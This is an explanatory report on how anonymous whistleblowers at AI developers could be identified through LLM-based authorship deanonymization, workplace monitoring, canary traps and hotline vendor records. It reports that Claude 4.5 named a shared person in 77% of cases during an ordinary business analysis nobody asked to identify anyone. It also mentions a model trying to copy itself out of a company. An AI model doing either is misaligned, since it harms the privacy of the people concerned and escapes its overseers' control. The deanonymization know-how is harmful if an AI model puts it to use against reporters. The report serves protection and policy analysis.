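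The author may not be on the company's list. Suppose one of the four described the meeting to a friend in another department, who then wrote the report and repeated the words "our review meeting". The probabilities the company assigned to the four would still add up to 100%, even though none of them wrote the report.

Australian law, as ASIC summarises it, prohibits harming an employee because they are suspected of making a protected report, even if they did not make one. Under ASIC's draft, a company should also assess, soon after receiving a report, the risk to other staff who might be suspected. If the report is anonymous, the company should consider whether others could readily identify the author or might do so during the investigation. This is sensible, but whoever does the assessment has to consider who the author might be, and any written record of it could become a list of suspects.

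### When many people know

A detailed report can still be anonymous if enough people know the details. Suppose the invented developer had told all its staff that it was dropping the failed run because of a faulty machine. An employee who disagreed with the decision could then name the model, the date and the manager responsible, and about 3,000 people could still have written the report. Unlike the vaguest version of the spill report, this one would give an investigator many details to check.

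The author would have to report only what everyone had heard. If the report added that the machine had passed its checks that morning, and only the six people on the team knew this, the possible authors would again be limited to those six. The company would also have to realise how far the news had spread. Even if gossip had carried it to a hundred people, a manager who believed that only six knew would suspect those six, and access logs showing who opened the file might reinforce that belief.

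Past dissent does much less to identify the author when there are many candidates. If the company considers the objector seven times as likely as each other candidate to be the author, the objector's chance of being the author is 70% among four people but about 0.2% among 3,000. To reach even 25% among 3,000, the company would have to consider the objector a thousand times as likely as each of the others.

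## How accurately can software match an anonymous text to a person?

A report that leaves out every revealing fact can still help identify its author, because people choose words differently. Stylometry infers who wrote a text from measurable writing habits. It often relies on small words such as "is" and "that", which everyone uses but at different rates. Software counts these words in texts by each candidate, then picks the candidate whose rates best fit the anonymous text. Newer methods use language models, which can also match a text to a person by its subject matter. Accuracy ranges from little better than guessing to above 90%, depending mostly on how much information the software has.

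### Matching by style

Before language models, accuracy fell sharply as the number of candidate authors grew. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) cites accuracy of over 90% with 50 candidates and 25% with 100,000. Random guessing would have been right 2% and 0.001% of the time, respectively.

According to Wang, these methods need several thousand words of other writing by each candidate, and the anonymous text should usually be at least several hundred words long. Each text should have a single author, and the candidates' samples should be roughly the same kind of writing as the anonymous text, which nobody should have edited heavily.

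An employer could meet many of these conditions. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) discusses a scenario that researchers call "Alice the anonymous blogger versus Bob the abusive employer", in which Bob needs to compare an anonymous complaint only with his own employees' writing. Wang tested a similar case, based on a games company called Machine Zone that had gone to court to learn who wrote a critical review of it on the website Glassdoor. Wang wanted to see what might have happened if the company had used stylometry instead, and used 17 writers from a research collection in place of the staff, with about 6,500 words from each.

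In a single example that Wang offers only as an illustration, a simple program ranked the true author first among 17 people, but with a probability of only 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess. A manager who saw such a list could easily assume that the person at the top wrote the text, even though the program assigned 82% of the probability to the other 16 people.

### Matching by meaning

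A scientist's description of a recent project may identify it as clearly as its title would. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to find the 24 interviews with scientists that discussed published work. An AI agent (a language model that can run its own web searches) then looked for matching publications.

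The agent found the right publication for six of the 24 interviews, and each interview took about four minutes and cost under $0.50. Some of the six publications were theses, which have a single author, while a publication with several authors only narrows the search to that group. Li checked the matches by hand and rejected a seventh, which the model had rated "very high" in confidence, because the project described in the interview had probably not been published yet. When Li told Anthropic, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

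Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran their own agent on 33 of the same scientists' interviews. They judged that it named nine people correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the other 22. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the true names, so these counts are estimates.

Lermen and colleagues tested the method on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for technologists, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a language model remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent to identify each person. It got 226 right and 25 wrong, at $1 to $4 per profile. An employer could easily afford to do this for every report it receives. But people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say these profiles are much easier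 to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, avoided the problem of unknown names by using invented interviews. They gathered public information about 822 people who had introduced themselves on the discussion site Reddit, and had a language model write an interview for each in which that person talks about using AI at work. They then removed direct identifiers and tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. The scoring was a little generous, because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere among a model's suggestions.

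Software identified nearly half of the 822 people, but these people had presented themselves and their web pages to strangers, and Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the whole population. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%, though they may have missed some. Rates also varied by occupation. Counting only confident answers, the models identified on average 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's institution, field and publications are public and together fit only one person. Many AI safety researchers have a similar public record.

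Clues that identify nobody on their own can identify a person when combined. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a well-known data set of Netflix film ratings. Each model received two of a person's ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates, and had to pick which of 1,000 anonymous records belonged to that person. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for an older method designed for the task (60.2% with a looser setting for dates). Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did worse than the older method, at 53.3%.

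### One text and no web search

All of these agents except the one in the Netflix test could search the web. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested a model without web search in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave it one text and asked who wrote it, without listing candidates or providing samples of their writing.

Their most relevant test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. A reviewer criticises the methods and evidence of other AI researchers, much as the author of a safety report might. The reviews had never been public, and only one member of the research team, who had helped to run the conference, handled them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. There were 3,342 possible reviewers, and the model was not given their names.

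The model can do this only for people whose writing, or writing about them, was probably in its training data. Desai and colleagues asked it separately to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown. In a smaller set of reviews from six researchers, Claude Opus 5.5 identified 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior and 23% of those by the other four. A well-known researcher is therefore more at risk from this method than a junior engineer who makes the same complaint.

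Subject matter explains only part of the result. For each of 34 recent papers on language technology, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to suggest two researchers who work on the paper's problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it succeeded for 76% of the papers. The models' built-in safeguards blocked few requests, and even the two models that refused most often refused fewer than 2%.

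### Precision and recall

Accuracy can be measured in two ways here. Recall is the share of people the software correctly identifies, out of all those it could have identified. Precision is the share of the names it gives that are correct. In the Hacker News test, recall was 67% (226 of 338) and precision was 90% (226 of the 251 names given). For the 33 scientists, recall was 27% and precision was about 82%.

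Recall is the main concern for an employee deciding whether to report, because it measures how often software finds the author. Precision matters more to a manager once the software has named someone, and to the person named.

An investigator can usually raise precision by ignoring uncertain answers, but this lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues also tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they set the threshold for 90% precision, they correctly matched 54% of the profiles, and at 99% precision they still matched 45%.

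Language models can often do this sorting themselves. For six of Wen and Li's configurations, between 18% and 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the models rated high or very high in confidence. These confidence ratings were much less reliable for some other models. Desai and colleagues found something similar on recent public texts, where Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it gave its confidence as 25% or more, though only a quarter of its answers reached that level.

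Most of these tests guarantee that the right answer exists. An employer that compares a report with a list of suspects has no such guarantee, since the author may not be on the list. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

Precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

π is the probability that the author is on the list. If the author is on the list, the software names the right person with probability T and a wrong one with probability F. If the author is not on the list, the software names someone with probability N. Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 60%, F is 5% and N is 25%.

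| Chance that the author is on the list | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 36% |

The same software could therefore be right nine times in ten or just over one time in three, depending on something the employer may not know. An investigator can partly make up for this by accepting only stronger matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated that, even if only one in 10,000 of the people they searched for had a match, 90% of the matches their method reported could be correct, and it would find about 9% of the people who had one.

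A wrong match can implicate an innocent person. Wen and Li looked at cases in which the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else. In 81.6% of them, it named a specific innocent person. They argue that a defence that sends an investigator after somebody else only shifts the harm to that person.

A colleague wrongly matched to an anonymous report could disprove the match no more easily than a manager's guess. The match may also seem to confirm a suspicion the manager already had. But if the manager supplies a list of four names, software that chose at random would name the manager's main suspect one time in four.

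### Would it work on a workplace report?

No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on real workplace reports. Wang's Machine Zone example used other people's writing. The test closest to a real team is by Ko and colleagues, who gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, with names and other direct identifiers masked. The agent correctly named one member by combining hints about workplace, research topic, location and dates with public information. This was a single success, and the agent had many conversations, whereas an employer may have only one report.

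A short list of suspects is of limited use if the software has no samples of their writing. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave open-source language models only the candidates' names. The best model chose correctly 43.3% of the time among three candidates, where random guessing would score 33.3%, and 8.0% of the time among 15, where guessing would score 6.7%.

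Accuracy depends heavily on the writing samples available. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a method that reached about 85% accuracy with ten candidates and only one sample from each. An employer may have years of emails, memos and comments from every member of a team. But the 85% figure comes from film-site and blog texts, whose authors may well write about different subjects. Six people who evaluate the same model all write about the same subject, so an investigator would have to rely more on style.

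This also limits what the web-search results can show about an employer's ability to identify an author. An agent searching the whole internet makes a lot of progress by working out someone's field, institution and project, but the employer of a six-person evaluation team knows all of that before opening the report. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues found that recall was higher in a smaller pool, at 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts compared with 55% with 89,000. Recall may not be higher still among six close colleagues, because they resemble each other far more than 1,000 strangers do.

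Longer texts are also easier to match to a person. In *AuthBench* (2026), a large multilingual test of matching texts by author, the best system put a correct match among its top five suggestions 18.7% of the time for short documents and 54.3% for the longest. Desai and colleagues found a similar gap for fiction, where Fable 5.2 correctly matched 14% of stories under 500 words (roughly a page) to their authors, and 43% of those over 4,000.

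A one-page report is therefore hard to match to its author, but a reporter who goes on to answer questions through an anonymous mailbox gives the software more text and more facts to match. Lermen and colleagues linked two halves of the same person's Reddit activity using only the films they discussed. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

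Shared writing habits probably help to hide an author. If everyone on a team uses the same template and colleagues edit each other's documents, their documents show less of any one person's style. Drafting with AI may obscure it further. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 recent journal reviews, of which a commercial detector flagged 770 as AI-written. The models identified the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those 770. Having AI reword a human-written text protected the author less. If a team's internal documents are also largely AI-written, an employer would have fewer useful samples than the size of its archive suggests.

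An employer might also get a name without asking for one. Ko and colleagues gave models two tables of ten records each, with exactly one person in both, and asked for an ordinary business analysis. Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 77% of cases, and GPT-5 in 13%. An investigator who asked an AI assistant to check a report against meeting records could conceivably receive a suspect's name as well. Adding an instruction to protect privacy cut the rates to 7% and zero, but the investigator would have to think to add it.

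Current software can probably identify who wrote a long report if that person has published a lot, but it may well fail on a single page by one of six similar colleagues. An employer would not need certainty to act on a match, however. Researchers let their software decline to answer and count its mistakes, but a manager deciding whom to keep off the next sensitive project might rely on a weak match and never learn that it was wrong.

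## What can an employer's own monitoring reveal about a reporter?

An employer that cannot identify an author from a report's wording may still be able to do so from the computer records its security team keeps to detect theft and sabotage. Company laptops and the services they connect to can record which files an employee opened, what they printed and which websites they visited.

### From the laptop to the hotline

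In the invented example, a report about a dropped test run could have come from four people. Suppose the author prepares it at work. They search the company's chat system for the decision to drop the run, open the test results and take a screenshot. They ask the company's AI assistant to tidy the draft, print a copy to check it, and open the hotline's web page.

| Layer | What it may record |
|---|---|
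| Single sign-on (one login for many services) | Which services the employee used, when and from which device |
| Endpoint agent (security software on the laptop) | Programs run, files opened or copied, and sometimes keystrokes or the screen |
| Chat system | Search terms, messages and when the employee was active |
| Document system | Who opened, edited or downloaded each file |
| Screenshot controls | That the employee captured the screen, and in which program |
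| AI assistant | The draft, each requested change and the account that sent them |
| File properties | The author's account name and the times of editing |
| Printer | The account, file name, number of pages and time |
| Name lookups | The name of each website the laptop tried to reach |
| Web proxy (a relay for the company's internet traffic) | The destination, time and amount of data, and sometimes the text |

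A company may collect only some of this, but much of it comes from ordinary security tools. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, sorts protections for an AI company's technical secrets into five levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. The first level includes endpoint agents on important devices, and the second includes filtered name lookups. The third includes limits on screenshots and printing, and software that looks for sensitive data leaving the company. The researchers suggest that most leading AI developers may already have the measures at the lower levels.

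The AI assistant could be the most revealing item in the table. Rewording a report with AI may disguise the author's style, but a company-run assistant may keep the original text under the author's account. An investigator could then search for a phrase from the report and find the draft.

A reporter who prints a report and mails it may still be identified. Marcum and Young imagine an employee who types a complaint at work, prints it on an office printer and mails it to the company. The company finds invisible marks showing that the letter came from one of its printers, then checks its system logs to see who printed it. It later dismisses the employee without mentioning the letter, which leaves no clear evidence of retaliation.

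### What encryption hides

Most websites, including hotline pages, encrypt the data they exchange with the browser, so anyone watching the company's network could not read the report. They could still see that the laptop had visited the page, because the laptop normally has to look up the site's address by name before connecting. OpenAI's hotline has "integrityline" in its web address, so one search of the lookup records would find every company device that had tried to open it.

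The amount of data recorded in a network log could also help to distinguish the person who filed a report from a colleague who only read the instructions. Reading a web page mostly involves downloading, whereas filing a report with three attachments involves a noticeable upload.

Sometimes the employer can read the text as well. A browser trusts a website if an authority on the browser's list vouches for it. If the company adds itself to that list by installing a root certificate, its proxy can pose as the hotline, decrypt the report, and encrypt it again before passing it on. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect AI models from theft, says a device should have monitoring software, such as installed root certificates, before it connects to an internal network. The study places this measure in the second-lowest of its five security levels, so it is a fairly basic precaution. A company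 can exempt particular sites from decryption, but an endpoint agent that captures the screen would still record the report before the browser encrypted it.

Even a bare record of visits to the hotline page could be enough to identify the author. The company gave the candidate who had objected at the review meeting a 70% chance of being the author and the other three 10% each. Suppose one of those three opened the page on a company laptop in the hour before the report arrived, and no other candidate did. If an author would use a company laptop one time in five, and anyone else would happen to open the page in a given hour one time in a thousand, the chance that the visitor is the author rises from 10% to about 97%. If none of the four had opened the page on a company laptop, the original odds would not change, because any of them could have used another device.

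The result depends heavily on how often staff visit the hotline without filing a report. On the day a company sends staff their yearly notice of whistleblowing rights, dozens of people may follow a link to the hotline, so a reporter's visit that day would reveal little.

Using a personal phone on a home connection avoids the company's network, but the time of the report can still narrow the list of candidates. Suppose the company learns that the report arrived at 2.20 on a Wednesday afternoon. Even without a record of the report itself, the company can check calendars and door records, which show that the objector was giving a talk at the time and one of the others was on a flight with no internet. Two candidates remain, and the company's suspicion of each rises from 10% to 50%.

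### Individually marked copies

A company can also give each reader a slightly different copy of a document, so that it can trace a leaked passage to one reader's copy. Security specialists call this a canary trap. If six places in a document can each be worded in two ways, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible versions, enough to give a different one to each of the 40 people in the invented company who can see the model's results.

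The marks may be in the layout, the wording or the facts. Paraphrasing a document would remove a mark in its wording, but not one in its facts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting "slightly altered training recipes, parameter settings, or internal documentation" and watching for them outside authorised channels. They place this, along with hidden markers for each user or team in copies of critical data, at the fourth of their five levels, where a company is trying to keep out state-sponsored hackers. Their study does not show how many developers use these measures.

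A researcher who attaches a marked file to a safety report, or repeats an altered number from it, could reveal their identity without realising it. The altered number could also damage the report, because an investigator who compares it with the genuine file would find a mismatch and might conclude that the reporter had been careless. A mark identifies whose copy was used, but that person may not be the reporter if colleagues share files.

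### Why AI developers monitor staff closely

AI developers have strong reasons to watch for theft by insiders. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's restrictions. RAND interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights and included an insider threat programme in its third security level. Such a programme also helps against outsiders, because a hacker who has taken over an employee's account looks like an employee. Intruders once got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not disclose the breach publicly.

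RAND's security levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker, and do not prescribe a level for any company. RAND's newsletter, however, listed insider threat programmes among the steps that AI organisations could take right away.

Ideas are harder to protect than weights because a colleague can explain a new training method in a conversation, and this pushes companies towards monitoring people as well as files. At their third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for software that learns each employee's normal behaviour and raises an alert when that behaviour changes. At the fourth, they add a surveillance programme that combines building-entry records, travel, unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of communications.

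The framework also recommends whistleblower protection at its second level, so a company following it would have that protection before introducing the heavier surveillance. But the recommendation is a single sentence about letting staff report security concerns without fear of reprisal, and it does not address whether the later surveillance should exclude those reports. The 20 experts at the framework's workshop included many security specialists and one person with expertise in AI safety, but none was listed as a specialist in whistleblowing.

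Their central recommendation, compartmentalisation, creates a separate problem for reporters. It divides secrets among small groups so that few people know everything. From the third level upwards, each group has a formal list of the people allowed in. This makes theft harder, but it also gives the company a list of suspects for any report about that group's work. More effective compartments admit fewer people, so their lists are shorter.

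In Europe, companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to protecting against insider threats, which under the code include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. They must run background checks on people with access to unreleased weights, install tools that detect suspicious activity on all networks and devices, and have a security team monitor alerts. They must also carry out periodic "personnel integrity testing", a term the security appendix does not explain. These duties apply only to companies that sign, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. None of the duties requires a company to read its employees' messages.

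California's penalties favour security over anonymous reporting. Kodama and Chen explain that a large developer must describe in its published safety framework how it protects unreleased weights. Under SB 53, the state can fine the developer for departing from that framework, but not for running a poor anonymous channel. A company that had promised thorough monitoring might therefore hesitate to exempt its hotline from that monitoring.

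### Tracing leaks at OpenAI

In October 2023 OpenAI said it was continuing to invest in "insider threat safeguards" for its unreleased weights, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It later advertised for investigators who would find insider threats by "correlating data from various sources", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*.

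In early 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security staff were using ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. It then reportedly finds files or conversations containing the published information and lists who had access to them. The headline of the original story, Palazzolo's *to catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, also mentions access logs.

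The account comes from a single unnamed source, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The method is still plausible because it needs little more than a language model and permission to search. It also follows the same steps that reduced the invented company's 3,000 employees to four suspects, and it takes minutes when a manager might need days.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used the tool on a report to its hotline. Nothing in the method as described would prevent this, because an anonymous report is also text that contains internal information. OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy also does not currently forbid staff from seeking out an anonymous reporter.

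Such a tool would also miss an author who had only heard about the dropped run in conversation, because they would not appear in any access list.

A leak investigation could also expose a reporter by accident. Suppose a newspaper publishes a story about the dropped run a month after someone reported it internally. A security team looking for the newspaper's source would search the same files and the same week's web traffic, and might find an employee who had opened the hotline page but never spoken to a journalist. The company would then suspect that employee of the leak and know who had filed the report.

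### Catching thieves without exposing reporters

A researcher gathering evidence for a safety report can look much like a spy in an employer's logs. Both may open files outside their usual work, take screenshots, print documents and stay late. Software that flags unusual behaviour could therefore draw the security team's attention to a reporter before they have reported anything.

Collecting fewer records would be a poor way to protect reporters. Records help guard against the theft of a dangerous model's weights, one of the outcomes that safety researchers fear most, and some reports are about weak security. Logs can also support a reporter's claims or clear a colleague whom a manager has wrongly suspected. If the evaluation team deleted a failed run, the document system may show who deleted it and when, which would be far stronger evidence than an anonymous person's memory.

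Keeping the records but restricting how people use them is more promising than excluding the hotline from logging. Exclusion is meant to ensure that no record of a visit exists. A security team would object that a thief could then try to smuggle data out undetected through the hotline's upload form. The company could limit the size of attachments, but a valuable idea may fit on one page. The exclusion would also have to cover every layer of monitoring. If the proxy ignored the hotline while the endpoint agent still recorded the browser's history, the visit would remain on file.

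An employer could instead have every company laptop open the hotline page automatically at random times, so that a recorded visit reveals little. This would leave the security logs intact. It would not hide the upload of a long report unless the laptops also sent dummy reports of a similar size, and monitoring software on the laptop could still record the author typing.

Staff could instead report from a personal device, which requires no change to the company's systems, but they may have no safe way to take evidence with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, at their fourth level, banning personal devices from secure areas and searching people for documents and drives as they leave. An employee who obeyed those rules could report only what they remembered. The company would also still have records of which files they had opened.

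A company could also bar security staff from reading anonymous reports. This would keep the logs, which security staff hold, separate from the text of the reports, which only the compliance team would see. But some reports need the security team's attention. If a researcher warns that outsiders can reach the weights, the people who can fix the problem need enough detail to find it, and those details may point to the author. Compliance also needs some of the logs to check whether a report is true.

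The company could partly solve that second difficulty by releasing the record of who changed the results file and withholding the record of who read it. To check the report about the dropped run, an investigator needs to know who changed the file, but seldom who read it. Withholding the record of readers would protect an author who had only read the file, but not one who had also changed it, as members of a six-person evaluation team probably would have.

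Finally, a company could require approval from someone outside, such as an independent lawyer, before anyone searches for a reporter's identity. The main objection is delay, because a security team cannot wait for approval while someone is copying model weights. An emergency exception would deal with this, but a company could apply it too broadly, and the outsider would usually have only the company's account of why the search was urgent.

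Identity searches are also hard to define. Security teams routinely check who opened a file, which could reveal who wrote a report even if nobody mentioned the report. An approval rule would therefore work only if the company also recorded its investigators' searches and let the outsider inspect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, for other purposes, requiring two people to be present for access to the most sensitive secrets and writing important access records to storage that nobody can erase. Applied to searches of staff records, these measures would make it harder for one investigator to look up a reporter secretly. They would do little to stop two investigators working together unless the outsider checked the records afterwards.

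## What does an outside hotline vendor know and keep?

A researcher who reports from a personal phone or laptop avoids most of the employer's monitoring, but the hotline vendor still receives the report and perhaps data about the sender. NAVEX, the vendor Anthropic uses, publishes much of its standard contract and privacy terms. Its EthicsPoint hotline seems designed to keep an anonymous reporter's name from the employer. But the terms don't make clear whether NAVEX holds data that could identify the reporter, and they give the employer control over most of what NAVEX stores.

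### How a report reaches the employer

A reporter can fill in a web form or phone a call centre. According to Georgia Tech's staff guide, *Taking a Closer Look at EthicsPoint* (2018), the form asks for the organisation, the type of concern, the location and whether the reporter wants to stay anonymous. It also accepts files. NAVEX's *Frequently asked questions* explains that callers answer the same questions and an interviewer types their answers into the form.

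The system then issues a random case number, called a Report Key, and the reporter chooses a password. NAVEX makes the report available to the people at the employer who handle that type of concern, but not to anyone accused in it. The people handling the report can post questions, which the reporter answers by logging back in or phoning again. A reporter who loses the key or password has to file a new report and mention the old one to link the two.

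A telephone report may involve more people. Supervisors listen to some calls live to check quality, and the call-centre company Teleperformance helps run the European service, according to NAVEX's *Hotline Reporting Contact Center*, a datasheet from about 2021. NAVEX's *Service Hosting Providers* mentions subcontractors who use staff around the world for languages other than English. For WhistleB, its other hotline product, NAVEX lists an outside translation firm and Microsoft's machine translation, which NAVEX says stores no text.

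Phoning can help hide a reporter's writing style because the interviewer writes the report, but the interviewer may add other clues to the reporter's identity. University of Puget Sound's *CCH FAQs* (2025) says that the Campus Conduct Hotline, a different service, does not record its interviews but encourages interviewers to note whether a caller seems angry, drunk or tearful. If a manager had seen one of four suspects in tears that afternoon, such a note could help identify the caller.

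Other vendors handle voices differently. One lets callers leave a recorded message for a consultant to transcribe. Ethicontrol promises in *Specialised contact center* that the call centre immediately deletes whatever it passes to the reporting platform, and Notified advertises technology that distorts callers' voices in *Whistleblower Hotline Reporting*. The deletion and the distortion are both sales claims that a caller could not easily check.

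### Why use a vendor?

A vendor is less likely than a manager to recognise a caller, and it can keep its line open at all hours. NAVEX says fewer than 12% of reports arrive during business hours, so a line that closed in the evening could miss many of them.

NAVEX gives its interviewers three weeks of initial training in interviewing, report writing and privacy, and says they typically have three years' experience in its call centre. This background should help them get a clear account from a frightened caller, but it will not teach them why one missing evaluation run matters, so the written report may omit details an expert would need. The caller can correct the report later through the mailbox.

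Some technical details should perhaps not go to a call centre. A developer might reasonably object to an interviewer typing out how a model helped with a biological weapon. NAVEX's *Master Services Agreement* (July 2026 version) forbids clients to use the service for certain kinds of controlled military technical data, so a researcher on a defence project might have to leave out the facts that made the concern serious.

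### What NAVEX records

NAVEX's *Privacy Statement* (2025) lists the data that each product may collect, and its *Cookie Statement* (2025) covers the small files that websites store in a browser. NAVEX's *Data Processing Addendum* (2023), a contract for clients of its British subsidiary, covers storage and backups. The table draws on these three documents, the hotline's own FAQ and Georgia Tech's guide.

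| Data | Stated practice | How long NAVEX keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Report and follow-up messages | NAVEX stores them for the employer | As long as the employer chooses |
| Network address | The FAQ denies keeping connection logs; the privacy statement allows automatic collection | As the employer directs, if NAVEX collects it |
| Caller's number or voice | The privacy statement's list for EthicsPoint includes neither | Unclear |
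| Cookies | The public form uses only those it needs, and none for tracking or advertising | Some disappear when the browser closes |
| Hidden properties of uploaded files | Georgia Tech tells reporters to remove personal information first | Probably as long as the report |
| Backups | NAVEX overwrites them in a regular cycle | Typically 30 days |

NAVEX may have data that its privacy statement doesn't list. In the United States, a company that pays for a toll-free number can often get a caller's number even if the caller has blocked it. The phone company may also have its own record, and NAVEX leaves telephone carriers off its list of subcontractors because they only route information.

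NAVEX's two statements about network addresses are hard to reconcile. In the FAQ, NAVEX says that EthicsPoint "strips away Internet addresses" and that NAVEX keeps no "internal connection logs" containing them. In the privacy statement, NAVEX says it may automatically collect addresses from users of its applications to keep its systems secure. NAVEX's systems must handle a visitor's address at least briefly, because a web server needs it to send the page back.

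Both statements could be true. The privacy statement also covers products that employees log into by name, and NAVEX may treat the hotline differently. Alternatively, "internal" may exclude the logs of a firewall or an outside hosting company.

Euronext's *The importance of confidential whistleblowing reporting* describes a case in which an IT firm installed a whistleblowing system that left records of its users in firewall logs. Anyone with access to the logs could have identified a whistleblower. Turning off logging in the reporting software does not turn it off in the equipment around it. The IT firm and its client were each fined €40,000 under European data protection law. Euronext sells a competing service, so it has an interest in telling the story, but the technical problem is common.

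NAVEX could also link a report to a researcher through its other products. It sells online compliance training, for which it may hold each employee's name, email address, supervisor and the time they finished a course. If a researcher took a NAVEX course at home on Monday and used the hotline from the same connection on Tuesday, and NAVEX logged the network address both times, it could match the anonymous report to a named account. NAVEX denies keeping such logs for the hotline, and its contract limits how it may use personal data. An employer could avoid this risk by choosing a hotline vendor that does not also hold named accounts for the employer's staff.

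Encryption protects reports from thieves more than from the vendor. NAVEX encrypts the hotline database's files on disk, so someone who stole a backup would need a digital certificate to open it. NAVEX presumably holds that certificate, since it runs the database. While the database is running, it decrypts reports for any authorised user. NAVEX lets its own staff in the United States, Britain or India connect remotely, depending on where a client's data is held. The accounting firm EY, a client, tells users of its hotline in a privacy notice that NAVEX's technical staff may see reports (EY, 2023).

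With end-to-end encryption, only the reporter and the intended recipients would hold the keys, and the vendor would store text it could not read. The vendor might still have the sender's network address and the time of the message. The vendor could not offer this protection to people who phone, because an interviewer has to hear what they say.

### What the employer cannot see

Georgia Tech assures its staff that it cannot trace their network addresses, because a third party hosts the reporting portal, but the third party may still have those addresses. EY's hotline lets anonymous reporters give a personal email address if they want to know when EY has replied. EY tells them that the address will not appear in the report but "will be held by NAVEX". NAVEX, but not EY, then has an address that would identify many reporters, and a hacker who broke into NAVEX's systems might get it. A reporter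 who checks the hotline for replies without asking for alerts avoids creating this record, but may miss an urgent question.

### The employer is the client

Under the standard agreement, data that NAVEX collects through a client's use of the service is the client's "exclusive property". NAVEX also promises to handle personal data only on the client's instructions, unless the law forbids it. If NAVEX held the network address behind an anonymous report, the employer, as the client, could therefore argue that it owned the address and ask for it.

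The agreement makes no exception for data that would identify an anonymous reporter. Whistleblower or privacy law might forbid the request in some places, and a client can negotiate different terms, as Anthropic may have done. If Anthropic's contract bars NAVEX from giving it such data, publishing that clause would make Anthropic's assurance that it "cannot unmask" reporters considerably more convincing.

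NAVEX has a commercial reason to refuse a client who asks for a reporter's identity. If NAVEX revealed it and this became known, employees at other companies might stop using their hotlines, and those companies would have less reason to pay for them. But the employer chooses the vendor and can switch to another, while the reporter has to use the hotline the employer has bought. The reporter would also be unlikely to learn whether NAVEX had refused or agreed.

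An anonymous reporter who asks NAVEX under their own name for a copy of their data, or for its deletion, could reveal themselves to their employer, because NAVEX forwards these requests to the client. If a court demands records, the agreement also requires NAVEX to notify the client where the law allows, but does not mention notifying the reporter.

NAVEX also reserves the right to disclose personal information without a court order for purposes such as investigating suspected illegal activity or abuse of its applications. An employer that considered a report malicious might try to use this to identify the reporter.

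Clients can check some of NAVEX's work. Independent auditors examine its security every year, outside testers try to break in, and NAVEX gives clients the results on request. Under the addendum, clients can also visit with 30 days' notice, but they pay by the hour after the first four. A good security audit doesn't show that NAVEX can't identify a reporter, because a company can store identifying data securely.

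### How long the report lasts

An employer that hires NAVEX decides how long NAVEX keeps reports while the contract runs. After the contract ends, NAVEX deletes the data from its live systems within 45 days, and backups typically last up to 30 days more. The employer may keep its own copies for longer.

Smaller vendors also let the employer choose how long to keep records. EthicsPortal's *Data Processing Agreement* offers retention periods of 12, 24, 36 or 60 months after a case closes. An employer may also impose a legal hold, an instruction to preserve records that a lawsuit might need. Whispr's *Trust Center* describes legal holds as part of its product and advises clients to set their own retention schedules.

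AI developers have published little about their choices. In its 2025 scores, the Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies 0 on whether they had a clear policy for retaining and deleting reports, though some may have unpublished policies.

Suppose the invented developer closes the case about the dropped test run in January 2027 and keeps the report for 60 months. By January 2032, software may be much better at matching a one-page report to its author. Deleting the report sooner would reduce that risk but could destroy evidence that the company had ignored a warning. It would be better to keep the report for years but delete any connection data within hours, since an investigator rarely needs a network address to find out whether a test was dropped.

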